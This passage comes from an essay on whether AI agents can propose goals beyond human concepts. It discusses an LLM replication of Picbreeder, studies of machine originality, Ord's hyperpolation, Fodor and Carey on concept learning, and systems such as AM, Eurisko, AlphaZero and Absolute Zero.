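of introducing one in 200 goals, the length of OMNI-EPIC's long run. OMNI-EPIC's failure to do so tells us almost nothing about whether it is less inventive than people. In any case, it had no equivalent of electricity to discover, because a physics simulator contains only the effects that its programmers put there.

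### Replacing the people in Picbreeder

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same task and let both keep going. The closest study to this is *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026). It replicates Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images with no set target, but replaces the visitors with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text.

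Every Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network. For each point, the network takes the coordinates x and y and the distance r from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. The program made offspring by randomly changing the network. Visitors picked the offspring they liked, bred from those, and eventually published an image that others could breed from. The site ran from 2008 to about 2016, and its surviving records include 9,758 published images with their ancestry.

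In the replication, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the images. At the start of each session, it saw 100 images from the shared archive and either picked one to breed from or started from random networks. It then looked at 15 images at a time and chose one or more parents for the next generation. After 20 generations, it published an image and gave it a title. The researchers fixed the session length because Gemini published quickly and stopped when it was free to decide when to finish. Each run had 2,000 sessions, with one image from each. The researchers ran every version six times with different random seeds.

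The people and the models used the same kind of network to draw images, and random mutations worked the same way for both. The main difference was who decided which images were worth keeping. Boden thought this judgment was the hardest part to program.

Earle and colleagues also tried giving the agents personalities. Another Gemini model wrote 1,000 of them, and each session used one at random. In a further version, a program made every choice at random.

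The table gives the averages for four measures. "Recognisable objects" is a score for how closely the images match the names of 1,824 common things. For visual coverage, the researchers picked 100 widely separated images from the archive and measured how far the remaining images were from them:

coverage = maxₓ minₖ d(x, cₖ)

Here d is the distance between embeddings, x is any image in the archive and c₁ to c₁₀₀ are the 100 chosen images. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions that a model wrote for the images. Tree balance is higher when the images' family tree branches more evenly.

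| Who chose | Recognisable objects | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

A single agent explored barely more than random choice did. It was better at producing recognisable things but kept repeating them, and its archives contained dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. With a memory of the last ten steps of a session, it published a huge number of nearly identical soda cans seen from above.

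The low tree balance of 0.235 reflects how often the agent returned to the same parents. Random choice gives the highest balance, so a high value isn't good in itself. Making half of the choices within each session random raised the balance only to 0.260. The images looked more varied, but most were still closely related, because Gemini kept choosing the same images at the start of each session.

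People also seem to have taken bigger steps from one picture to the next. Earle and colleagues traced the ancestry of two similar pictures of cars. The human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. Gemini's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, so it had reached car parts three steps before the end. These two lines are only an illustration, but they fit the evidence about repeated parents. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, suggests that people are better at recognising when a lucky accident is worth pursuing.

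With 1,000 personalities, the agents exceeded the human archive's semantic coverage by 0.004, well within the standard error of 0.013. Part of their score came from dense, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing, which made up 10% to 20% of these agents' archives. A captioning model must still describe each pattern and can write almost anything, so the captions may be far apart even when the images are equally meaningless. Novelty scores based on embeddings are unreliable in other settings too.

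The personalities did help, though. Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on captions, rose from 0.614 to 0.665, most of the way to the human figure. This suggests that part of the human advantage came from the number of people involved. Probably thousands of people used Picbreeder, each with their own tastes, whereas the single-agent version queried one model 2,000 times. With only ten personalities, the agents mostly stayed in separate parts of the archive. One agent, prompted to look for the colour of terracotta, produced a large set of almost identical reddish squares.

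A better model might not close the gap between the agents and people by itself, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human archive doesn't show people going beyond existing concepts either. Its best-known images depict faces, skulls, cars and other recognisable things, and one of the four measures rewards images for being recognisable. People seem to have explored the space better than the agents did, but neither group changed the rules of that space.

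### How models can still score higher for originality

In other studies, judges have rated models' ideas as more original than people's. Experts did so for research proposals, although Gupta and Pruthi later traced some of those proposals to existing work. Models' ideas were also rated more original in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), which asked 140 people and seven models to suggest new features for everyday products such as backpacks and desks. Some participants had to draw on a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus, while others started from an unmet need. One of the models, o3, then rewrote every idea, including its own, in the same style, and about 900 people rated them from 1 to 5.

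With a random source, people's ideas averaged 2.93 for originality. Llama 3.3, the lowest-rated model, averaged 3.02, which was not significantly higher, and o3 averaged 3.83. The random source helped people, who averaged 2.57 when they started from a need, but it made no overall difference to the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may reach distant ideas without help.

The best human ideas compared better with the models' ideas. Among the most original tenth from each group, people who had used a random source matched the models in one analysis and slightly beat them in another. One person imagined a lost phone that creates a small cyclone to carry itself back to its owner. Some of these ideas were original mainly because nobody would want them. A pickle-inspired desk that is green, smells of vinegar and leaks juice when squeezed scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.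 People often borrowed how the source looks or feels, such as by giving a cactus-inspired backpack thorns to deter thieves, while the models more often borrowed how it works, such as by giving the backpack spines that collect water from the air.

The gap was larger when Schapiro and colleagues tested association, analogy and blending. These are the average shares of valid answers:

| Task | 35 models | 75 people |
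| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The test suits language models. It uses random pairs of well-known things, such as photosynthesis and bread, so broad general knowledge helps a lot. The people were online volunteers without expertise, and a skipped question counted as a failure. Language models also judged the answers, and such judges tend to favour machine-written text, which is why Liu and colleagues avoided them. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain gaps of 20 to 37 percentage points, so models appear to be better than most people at combining two things on request.

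These findings are compatible with the Picbreeder result, because the average originality of single ideas is different from the variety of a whole collection. Suppose a model proposes the same clever backpack 100 times and judges give it a 4 each time, while 100 people propose 100 different backpacks that average 3. The model's ideas have the higher rating, but an archive of the people's ideas would be far more varied. Liu and colleagues' judges could hardly have noticed such repetition, since each saw only about 15 machine-written ideas spread over ten products.

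Some repetition of this kind occurs. Schapiro and colleagues found that one in five of the concepts models invented shared at least two properties with another model's answer to the same question. When asked to blend opera with documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera", and both operas took their melodies from the way people speak.

The tasks also differ in length. Liu and colleagues asked for each idea once and supplied both the product and the source of inspiration. On Picbreeder, an agent had to decide for itself what was worth developing, and each choice affected what later sessions could build on. A slight preference for one kind of image matters little in a single answer, but over 2,000 sessions it can fill an archive with soda cans. Open-ended agents also keep choosing their own goals, so I would give the Picbreeder result more weight here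 than the originality ratings.

The people weren't comparable either. Picbreeder's visitors came because they wanted to and published only what they liked, while the participants in the other two studies worked through a fixed list of questions. None of these experiments followed one person and one model through thousands of choices each. Doing so would show how much of Picbreeder's variety came from individual visitors and how much from their number.

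## Is a language model bound in principle to the concepts in its training text?

Comparisons with people measure what models usually produce, so a model could do badly in all of them and still occasionally go beyond human concepts. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current models can't go beyond them. If they are right, reading more agents' archives won't turn up a transformational goal, at least not from the kind of model most agents use.

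### The argument for a limit

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is a probability distribution that developers have fitted to human language, and everything it writes is a sample from that distribution.
2. An agent built on the model chooses its actions by the same sampling, so it picks whatever is likely to come next and stays within the conventions of the field.
3. Some agents can write new tools for themselves, but the model writes those too, so they have the same limits.
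4. Transformation requires altering or dropping one of the rules that define a field.
5. Such an agent can therefore combine and explore, but not transform.

Franceschelli and Musolesi call the third step a "seeming conundrum". To get past human limits, developers let agents make their own tools, but those tools come from a model of human language. On this view, a new tool only fills a gap in what the developer already programmed, much as GPT-4's copper sword filled a gap in Minecraft's equipment.

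Under this argument, a language model can still do impressive work. The paper mentions that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. The paper classes this as extrapolation because the formula continued a pattern in cases already worked out.

The second step doesn't hold if fine-tuning (further training after the first stage) has pushed the model away from the human pattern. Franceschelli and Musolesi say little more about this in their 2026 paper, but in their 2023 paper, *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, they called transformation "not achievable" with the training methods of the time. Other methods, they added, might let a model forget the rules it had learned and make new ones. They thought the usual fine-tuning made things worse, because it trained models towards answers that people had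 approved and left their writing less varied.

The 2023 version mostly blamed how developers trained models. The 2026 version extends the argument to agents with tools and memories, and adds the philosopher Toby Ord's diagnosis that these systems interpolate and extrapolate but don't "hyperpolate".

### Eggs at half heat

Ord (2024) coined the word "hyperpolation" in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* for a third way of generalising from examples. Suppose a cook boils eggs for two, four, six and eight minutes, always at full heat, and records how firm each one is. On a chart of time against heat, the four eggs lie on a straight line. Estimating the firmness of a five-minute egg at full heat is interpolation, and estimating that of a twelve-minute egg is extrapolation. Estimating the firmness of an egg boiled for five minutes at half heat is hyperpolation, because that point is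 off the line.

The exact definitions use weighted sums of the data points,

x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1

If every weight αᵢ is between 0 and 1, the sums fill the space between the points, called the convex hull. If the weights can also be negative or greater than 1, the sums fill a larger flat space called the affine hull. Reaching a new point inside the convex hull requires interpolation, reaching one outside it but inside the affine hull requires extrapolation, and reaching one outside the affine hull requires hyperpolation. If full heat is written as 1, any weighted sum of the four eggs has heat Σ αᵢ · 1 = 1, because the weights add up to 1, so no mixture of them has half heat.

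It may seem that nobody could say anything about half heat from these data, but Ord shows that such a leap is sometimes possible. Suppose scientists measure a wavy curve and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², and replacing it with y² gives

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

which describes circular ripples spreading from a point. The original curve is the slice through the ripples at y = 20. The whole surface is simpler than the slice, because the unexplained number has gone. Ord's other example is a lamp that throws a curved patch of light on a wall, from which one can work out the cone of light filling the room. Both examples depend on the larger pattern being simpler than the part that people observed, and Ord suspects that hyperpolation may give a single best answer only in such cases.

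Ord notes that this resembles Boden's transformation, which alters, adds or removes the dimensions of a conceptual space. For example, a cook who had never turned a stove's heat dial might not think of heat as something that could vary.

As an argument about language models, though, the geometry causes trouble. The popular complaint that these models "only interpolate" is almost certainly false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that the chance of a new point falling inside the convex hull of the data shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, unless the amount of data grows exponentially. Take 1,000 random points with 4,000 independent coordinates each. The chance that a new point falls within the range already seen on every coordinate is

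(999/1001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

and lying inside the convex hull is harder still.

The affine hull has the opposite problem. Normally, 4,001 points are enough for it to fill a 4,000-dimensional space. Developers train language models on far more texts than that, so if each text is a point in such a space, no points are left outside the hull to hyperpolate to. Ord suggests measuring departures from the curved surface that the data lie close to. That makes sense for photographs, but nobody has mapped the surface on which human ideas lie. Deciding whether a goal is off that surface would mean deciding whether the goal is new, which is what the geometry was supposed to help with.

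Ord also describes machines that do hyperpolate. Some models turn one photograph into a short video, predicting pixels at later times from a single moment. They can do this because developers trained them on many clips, each pairing a first frame with what followed. Ord describes this as learning *to generalise*, rather than learning a generalisation as most systems do.

Something similar could be true of language models. Their training text contains many accounts of people dropping an assumption and working out what follows, as mathematicians did with the parallel postulate. A model might learn to do this from familiar cases and then apply it to an assumption that nobody has dropped. Ord doesn't make this argument. In 2024 he thought that generative models had yet to show such originality, partly because they appeared to have produced no new results in maths or science. They have produced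 many since, so that reason no longer holds. But proving a theorem that people had already stated doesn't require a new goal, so these results don't settle whether models can propose new goals.

### What the prompt can bring in

The first premise, that everything a model writes is a sample from a distribution fitted to human language, is true. But it limits the model less than it seems to. Improbable text can still be sampled, though text with a probability of one in 10⁶⁰ in practice never will be. More importantly, the distribution depends on the prompt.

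Suppose a sensor prints forty random digits and a program prompts the model to repeat them. Probably nobody has ever written that string. Even if the model wrote only digits, the prompt would raise its chance of producing the string from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to close to 1.

Forty random digits aren't a concept. But an agent in a strange enough environment would receive reports of events unlike anything in its training text, and its next goal would depend on those reports. Franceschelli and Musolesi accepted something close to this in 2023, writing that careful prompting could put a model in a completely unusual situation and so lead to very novel text. They gave much of the credit for surprising results to the person who wrote the prompt, but no person writes the unusual part of the prompt when it comes from an instrument.

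Franceschelli and Musolesi reply that the new information still goes to "the same, old LLM", which handles it as it learned to handle human language. This is a serious worry, and it applies to LMA3's relabeler too. But researchers can measure how well a model describes unfamiliar events. This ability probably differs between models, and the fact that a model samples its words doesn't determine how good it is.

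The premise about tools is weaker. Galileo's telescope was a tube with two lenses, which spectacle makers had been grinding for centuries, but it showed moons circling Jupiter that no book had mentioned. Likewise, a language model can write an entirely conventional program that returns a result nobody could have predicted, because the result comes from running the program and not from sampling the model. The maker's concepts still limit a tool, because somebody has to decide what it will measure. For example, a thermometer can measure a temperature that no one has ever recorded, but it can't measure colour.

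### Prompting a model to drop a rule

*Universe of Thoughts* prompts a model to drop a defining rule, which the last two steps of the argument imply a model won't do. The model proposes five changes to a problem's working assumptions, such as removing or inverting one, and then looks for solutions under the changes that pass the method's filter.

The researchers tested *Universe of Thoughts* on three problems they devised: directing traffic over a one-lane bridge, designing an electricity tariff, and getting separate social groups to mix. GPT-4o used each of seven methods to produce ten solutions per problem, and ten PhD students rated them. The creativity score is the average of novelty and usefulness, each rated from 0 to 1.

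| Problem | Changing the rules | Best other method with GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1, plain prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Electricity tariff | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Social groups | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Changing the rules seems to have helped a little on two of the three problems, but the solutions matter more here than the scores. The researchers' printed solution to the bridge problem treats each driver as a player trying to minimise their own travel time. It then calculates a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no driver could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and uses it as the timetable. John Nash published that idea in 1950, and researchers have applied game theory to traffic for decades. It also suits the problem badly, because the task was to minimise the average delay, and selfish drivers in equilibrium can all wait longer than they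 would under a coordinated schedule.

An automated measure rated such solutions by their distance from a short list of known ones. For the bridge, the list had three entries: switching at fixed intervals, switching when the queue is empty, and letting cars through in batches. A fourth idea from a traffic engineering textbook could have scored as novel. Across methods and problems, these novelty scores correlated with the students' at only 0.22, which could easily be chance with 27 pairs of scores.

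The method did worse on 100 tasks that called for scientific hypotheses. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it ranked sixth of seven methods and used about fifty times as many tokens as a single plain prompt. The model often changed an assumption but then didn't use the change. In one biology task about species richness, it relaxed its assumptions but then fell back on incomplete fossils and uneven sampling. When the researchers required it to work out one consequence of the change before answering, its rank on that task rose from seventh to an average of 2.5.

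The bridge solution transforms the problem as stated, because the model changed an assumption and found an answer that the old framing excluded. But people already knew the alternatives, so relative to existing knowledge the model was searching among known options. This fits Wiggins's result that changing the rules is itself a search at a higher level, since the same model carries out both searches. *Universe of Thoughts* therefore shows that a language model can drop a rule, but the bridge solution isn't evidence that it can drop one that people had never thought of dropping.

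### Moving the distribution

Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for fine-tuning, and it turns out to be a large one. Developers often train a model to raise a reward r while keeping it close to its original distribution P₀. The ideal result of such training has a standard formula:

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker pull back to the original. Suppose the original model proposes some goal once in a million tries, that this goal earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, and that β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the goal's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and its probability rises from 0.0001% to about 99.8%.

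In practice, the model has to propose a goal at least once before anything can reward it, which the formula leaves out. If reaching a goal takes six steps, each with a one in a thousand chance, the whole sequence has a chance of 10⁻¹⁸ and will practically never come up. But if every step is rewarded, and training makes each one reliable before the model tries the next, about 6,000 tries should be enough. Reward can therefore take a model very far from human text, provided that something rewards the intermediate steps.

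It then matters a great deal what does the recognising. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes rewards based on "human prejudgement" from rewards grounded in consequences. An expert who scores a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging, whereas a report from someone who has eaten the cake is a grounded reward, because the eater is part of the environment. A model trained on the expert's scores can't learn to prefer a recipe that the expert undervalues, however good the cake is.

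Silver and Sutton's best argument is a thought experiment about training an agent on human reasoning from different periods. An agent trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that can't test its ideas against the world in this way becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

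This argument is persuasive about physics, but not every change of concepts began with an experiment. The mathematicians who dropped the parallel postulate had no new observations to explain. They worked out what followed from dropping it and looked for contradictions. Silver and Sutton can account for this because they count a formal proof checker as an environment. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. But then "experience" includes checking one's own reasoning, and a language model with a proof checker already has some experience of this kind.

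Their proposal also deals more with how agents could pursue goals than with where new goals would come from. The user gives a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The reward is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. The paper lists many other possible signals, including profit, exam results, hunger, crop yields and energy consumption. People already have names for all of these quantities and already measure most of them. An agent might find a way to raise crop yields that no farmer would think of, but the goal of raising them would still have come from people.

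Some methods train a model on the results of its own actions without any reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) argues that an agent trained only on experts' demonstrations is "bound by the imagination and coverage of its training data". Its method has the agent try actions of its own, then trains it on what happens next. This partly answers the "same, old LLM" complaint, because the model's weights now depend on events that no person wrote down.

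Silver and Sutton have both started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge "without relying on human data", according to a company announcement, Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it was worth $5 billion by September 2026. Sutton's company is Oak Lab. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and a co-founder, Khurram Javed, also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

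### Where could a new part come from?

A simpler argument for a limit doesn't involve probability. The set of everything that can be made by combining some basic concepts already includes whatever further combining would produce. If a model only combines those concepts, it can never produce anything outside that set.

That is correct, but not very informative until somebody specifies the ways of combining. With only the number 1 and addition, we can produce only the positive whole numbers. Allowing subtraction as well gives zero and the negative numbers from the same starting number, and allowing division too gives fractions.

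No mixture of full-heat eggs reaches half heat, because averaging is a weak way of combining things. Words such as "not", "every" and "if" combine concepts in much stronger ways. The goal of proving a statement unprovable uses "list", "statement" and "step" to describe a proof, then adds the claim that no such list exists. Averaging older goals would not have produced that "no". A language model has all of these words, but that doesn't show whether it would ever combine them this way and recognize that the result was worth having.

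Naming a defined concept can also make a system much more likely to produce goals that use it, even though the name adds nothing to what the system can express. Suppose a definition takes eight tokens, and a goal uses it twice along with four other tokens. If each token has a probability of one in a thousand, the full 20-token goal has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If the concept has a one-token name that is as likely as the other tokens, the goal takes six tokens and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A few more such names could make a remote goal likely enough for the system to produce.

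Evolution shows how random changes and a test can go further than mixing existing traits. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and no mixture of those cells' visible traits would have produced an eye. Ord separates the question of how such different organisms could be specified from the question of how the good ones were selected. They could be specified because DNA is a code in which small random changes can eventually spell out any organism, and the good ones were selected because the environment tested them.

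Text is the same sort of code. Ord notes that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, even though the theory isn't in the Bible. A language model can likewise spell out anything, which answers Ord's first question. The second question is much harder for goals than for animals. An organism survives or it doesn't, but no comparable event shows that a goal was worth setting, as the standard of worth requires.

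### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people can't acquire concepts beyond what they can already express. If they can, then at least one kind of learner doesn't have this limit.

Fodor took learning a concept to mean forming and testing hypotheses. Suppose somebody teaches an agent the word "drawegg" by pointing at examples. The agent has to guess that a drawegg is an egg in a drawer and then check the guess against further cases. But to make the guess, it must already be able to represent an egg in a drawer, which is the concept it was supposed to be learning, so it gains only a word. On this view, learning never increases what a learner can express.

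Propositional logic provides a clearer case. It joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and has no word for "every". A learner limited to it could represent "egg 1 is cooked and egg 2 is cooked", and so on for any finite list of eggs. To learn "every", it would need the hypothesis that "every egg is cooked" is true when each egg, however many there are, is cooked, but that hypothesis already contains the idea the learner lacks.

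Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate or acquired by some route other than learning, such as maturation or a blow to the head. For a time he accepted that this applied to most concepts that have a single word, which would make even "carburettor" innate. Many philosophers take that as a sign that the argument is flawed.

If the argument that a language model is bound to the concepts in its training text works, it applies equally to people. It amounts to counting anything that can be defined from old concepts as part of the same conceptual space, so even the definition of unprovability falls within that space. By that standard, there is no example of a person doing what the model supposedly cannot.

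Fodor's argument also places any limit somewhere other than in the training text. A language model starts with random weights. If training counts as testing hypotheses, the hypotheses are all the functions the network could compute with some setting of its weights, and the designers fixed that range before the model processed any text. The range is enormous. Silver and Sutton point out that a model that can add to its own context can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. If training doesn't count as testing hypotheses, it is more like acquiring a concept from a bump on the head, and Fodor's argument doesn't apply to it.

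### Carey's reply, and what an agent would need

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children acquire concepts they couldn't previously express. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is number. Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects and roughly compare larger quantities. According to Carey, neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

Children then learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they learn a nursery rhyme. They know the order of the words but not what most of them mean. They work out "one" first, "two" some months later, and then "three". Eventually, often at around three and a half, they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the collection:

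number(next word) = number(word) + 1

This gives every word in the list an exact meaning, including "seven". Carey calls the process bootstrapping. The learner begins with a set of connected symbols that have little meaning, and works out what they mean later. Carey finds the same pattern in the work of scientists such as Kepler and Maxwell.

Critics reply that the child must have had the important parts already, because noticing the rule requires the idea of "one more". The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues added that checking the rule only for small numbers gives a child no grounds for assuming that it continues for ever. The same evidence fits a system in which the numbers start again after some point, as the hours do on a clock. Carey answers that having the materials for a concept is different from having the concept. That seems right, and it resembles the difference between what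 an agent could define and what it would reach in practice.

Bootstrapping suits language models in one respect, because it requires connected symbols and they have plenty of these. They learn how words relate from an enormous amount of text, often without any contact with what the words refer to. People's writing also supplies most of the meaning of existing concepts. To form a new concept, however, an agent would have to coin a term before it fully knew what the term meant, keep using it, and let later observations settle the meaning.

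The agents on the simulated island could begin to do this in their notes, which LMA3 couldn't. But children learn the counting list from adults, and people took many generations to develop it. An agent trying to form a new concept would have to build its own list, and the island agents had only thirty hours. Their model's weights also stayed fixed, so a useful new concept would have existed only in their notes, where it could easily be lost.

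## What are the strongest candidates for a goal from outside human concepts?

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that explored elementary mathematics without being given a problem to solve. AM created its own terms, kept them and generated questions about them. It started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and 250 rules of thumb for developing them. Lenat gave it no concept of number or proof.

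AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, such as "examples", "definition" and "worth", most of them blank at first. An agenda listed possible tasks with reasons for each, and the program always chose the task with the best reasons. Filling in a slot sometimes produced a new concept with blank slots of its own, which gave AM new goals, such as finding examples of that concept.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) traced how the program AM got from sets to arithmetic. AM had loosened its test for whether two lists were equal so that it checked only whether they were the same size. Following one of its rules, it then looked for a standard version of all lists of a given size. It made one by replacing every element with the same symbol, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". AM went on to define multiplication, divisors and primes. When it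 restricted addition to primes, it got the even numbers as sums, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture, first proposed in 1742.

Lenat considered about 130 of AM's roughly 200 new concepts defensible, and about two dozen significant. The others were "real losers", such as the set of even primes, which has one member.

### Numbers with many divisors

AM's best candidate came from a rule about extremes: if a function puts things in order, look at the things at either end. Applied to the number of divisors, one end gives the primes. At the other end, AM defined the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number:

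M = {x : d(y) < d(x) for every y < x}

where d(x) is the number of divisors of x. The set begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12. Lenat disliked AM spending so much time on it, being sure that primes were far more valuable.

AM found several members, split them into prime factors and detected a rough pattern in the exponents. It couldn't go much further because it had no logarithms. According to *Maximally-Divisible Numbers* (1976), an appendix to the thesis, Lenat and a colleague, Randall Davis, took over and worked out the pattern by hand. If pᵢ is a prime factor of a member and aᵢ is its exponent, then

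(aᵢ + 1) · log pᵢ

is roughly the same for all the prime factors. For example, 735,134,400 is 2⁶ · 3³ · 5² · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17. It has 7 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 1,344 divisors, and no smaller number has that many.

Lenat then learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same set in a 1915 paper, so the goal of describing these numbers fails the first of the four checks, the one for precedents. It does well on the other three because the definition picks out something that AM's own author had thought unpromising, anyone can test a proposed member, and nobody could ask about the pattern in the exponents without first defining the set. The goal is much closer to a new one than Voyager's copper sword or o3's negative pheromones.

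HR, a program from the 1990s, also produced a concept that at first seemed new. It defined the numbers divisible by their own number of divisors, such as 12, which has six. Its developer couldn't find them in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences and published them in February 1999 as a machine's invention. Less than six weeks later, two mathematicians wrote to say they had defined the same numbers in a 1990 paper.

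HR also defined a function that counts the ways to write n as a · b where a divides b. For 36 there are four: 1 · 36, 2 · 18, 3 · 12 and 6 · 6. The encyclopedia accepted this one, and the developer proved that the numbers where the function reaches a new record value are exactly the squares of Ramanujan's numbers. This time the developer claimed only that HR might have been first. The function has no known precedent, has an exact test and has led to at least one theorem, so it may be the best candidate from the older programs. However, a person chose it from HR's many sequences and did the work that made it interesting.

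### How much of this came from the programmer?

Lenat used "new" to mean new to his program, AM. For AM's most important discoveries, he also required that the idea be unknown to himself and the user. Otherwise AM's rules of thumb might "unconsciously encode a path" to something he already knew. Many of the rules came from studying how mathematicians work, and Lenat described them as "compiled hindsight".

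AM got some of its help from its programming language. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains that AM worked by editing short pieces of code in LISP, a language with deep ties to mathematics. A small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept therefore often produced another useful concept, while the same kind of change to a rule of thumb almost always produced something useless.

Outside critics found the program hard to learn from. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, a critical case study, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Dietterich, a computer scientist, complained in 1987 that nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase did identify one cause of failure: the rule that produced numbers worked only once because its output had no structure the rule could reuse.

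Under the three-part diagnosis, AM could extend its rules for what counts as a goal, because every new concept allowed new tasks. But it couldn't change its rules of thumb. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown considered this its main limitation.

### A program that could rewrite its own rules

Lenat built Eurisko to fix this. It stored its rules of thumb, the kinds of slot a concept could have, and the loop that controlled the program as concepts it could edit. In principle, Eurisko could change its rules, its search and, by adjusting each concept's worth, its standard. No language-model agent discussed so far could do all three. But Lenat reports that letting Eurisko modify its control code "has always resulted in bugs".

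Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament where players designed fleets of futuristic ships with a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebook by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko simulated battles for 1,300 hours, compared winning fleets with losing ones and wrote new design rules from the differences. It won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons.

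One of Eurisko's goals came from an accident. In a simulated battle, one side's last remaining ship was a tiny lifeboat that nothing could hit. Eurisko made a rule to include such a ship in every fleet, then began searching for a ship that could destroy one. It eventually found a slow, unarmoured design with a huge guidance computer and a single weapon that was normally useless. Nobody had listed destroying such a lifeboat as a goal in advance, and the simulator could test exactly whether a design achieved it.

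The goal still fails the first two checks. Finding an answer to the enemy's best defence is one of the oldest aims in war, and the rulebook already defined ships, weapons and hits. Lenat also reviewed the results every morning, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones, so a person was supplying part of the standard. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

### Chess concepts without words

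AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is more likely to have formed a new concept. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, so it couldn't have copied its ideas from people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched its neural network for concepts that chess players didn't have.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. They looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it fitted the activity from AlphaZero's own games better than the activity from human games. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves.

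All four got better at solving such positions. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style along with the particular concepts.

As evidence that a machine can form a concept that people lack, this is better than anything from AM. But AlphaZero had only one goal, which was to win, and the concepts were means to it. Someone could turn one into a goal by telling a player to reach positions that score highly on it. If h(s) is the network's activity in position s and v is the concept's direction, the test would be

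R(s) = v · h(s)

This concept has an exact test but no good description, whereas the parallel postulate was described long before there was a test. The concept may well pass the first two checks, but AlphaZero never proposed the goal, and nobody has shown that it leads to other goals.

### Models rewarded for posing problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies similar training to a language model that proposes its own tasks, solves them, and learns from both. The tasks are small programming puzzles of three kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code confirms that a task is valid and supplies the correct answer.

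If p is the share of attempts that solve a task, the proposer's reward is

1 − p when 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

A task solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, while a task that is never solved earns nothing. As the solver improves, old tasks earn less and the proposer has to find harder ones.

The models behind Voyager and OMNI-EPIC are fixed. The proposer's weights change with the results, which really does change how it searches for goals. But the three kinds of puzzle stay fixed, and so does the formula for what counts as a good task. A puzzle about an odd little program may have no exact precedent, but it needs no new definition and leads only to harder puzzles.

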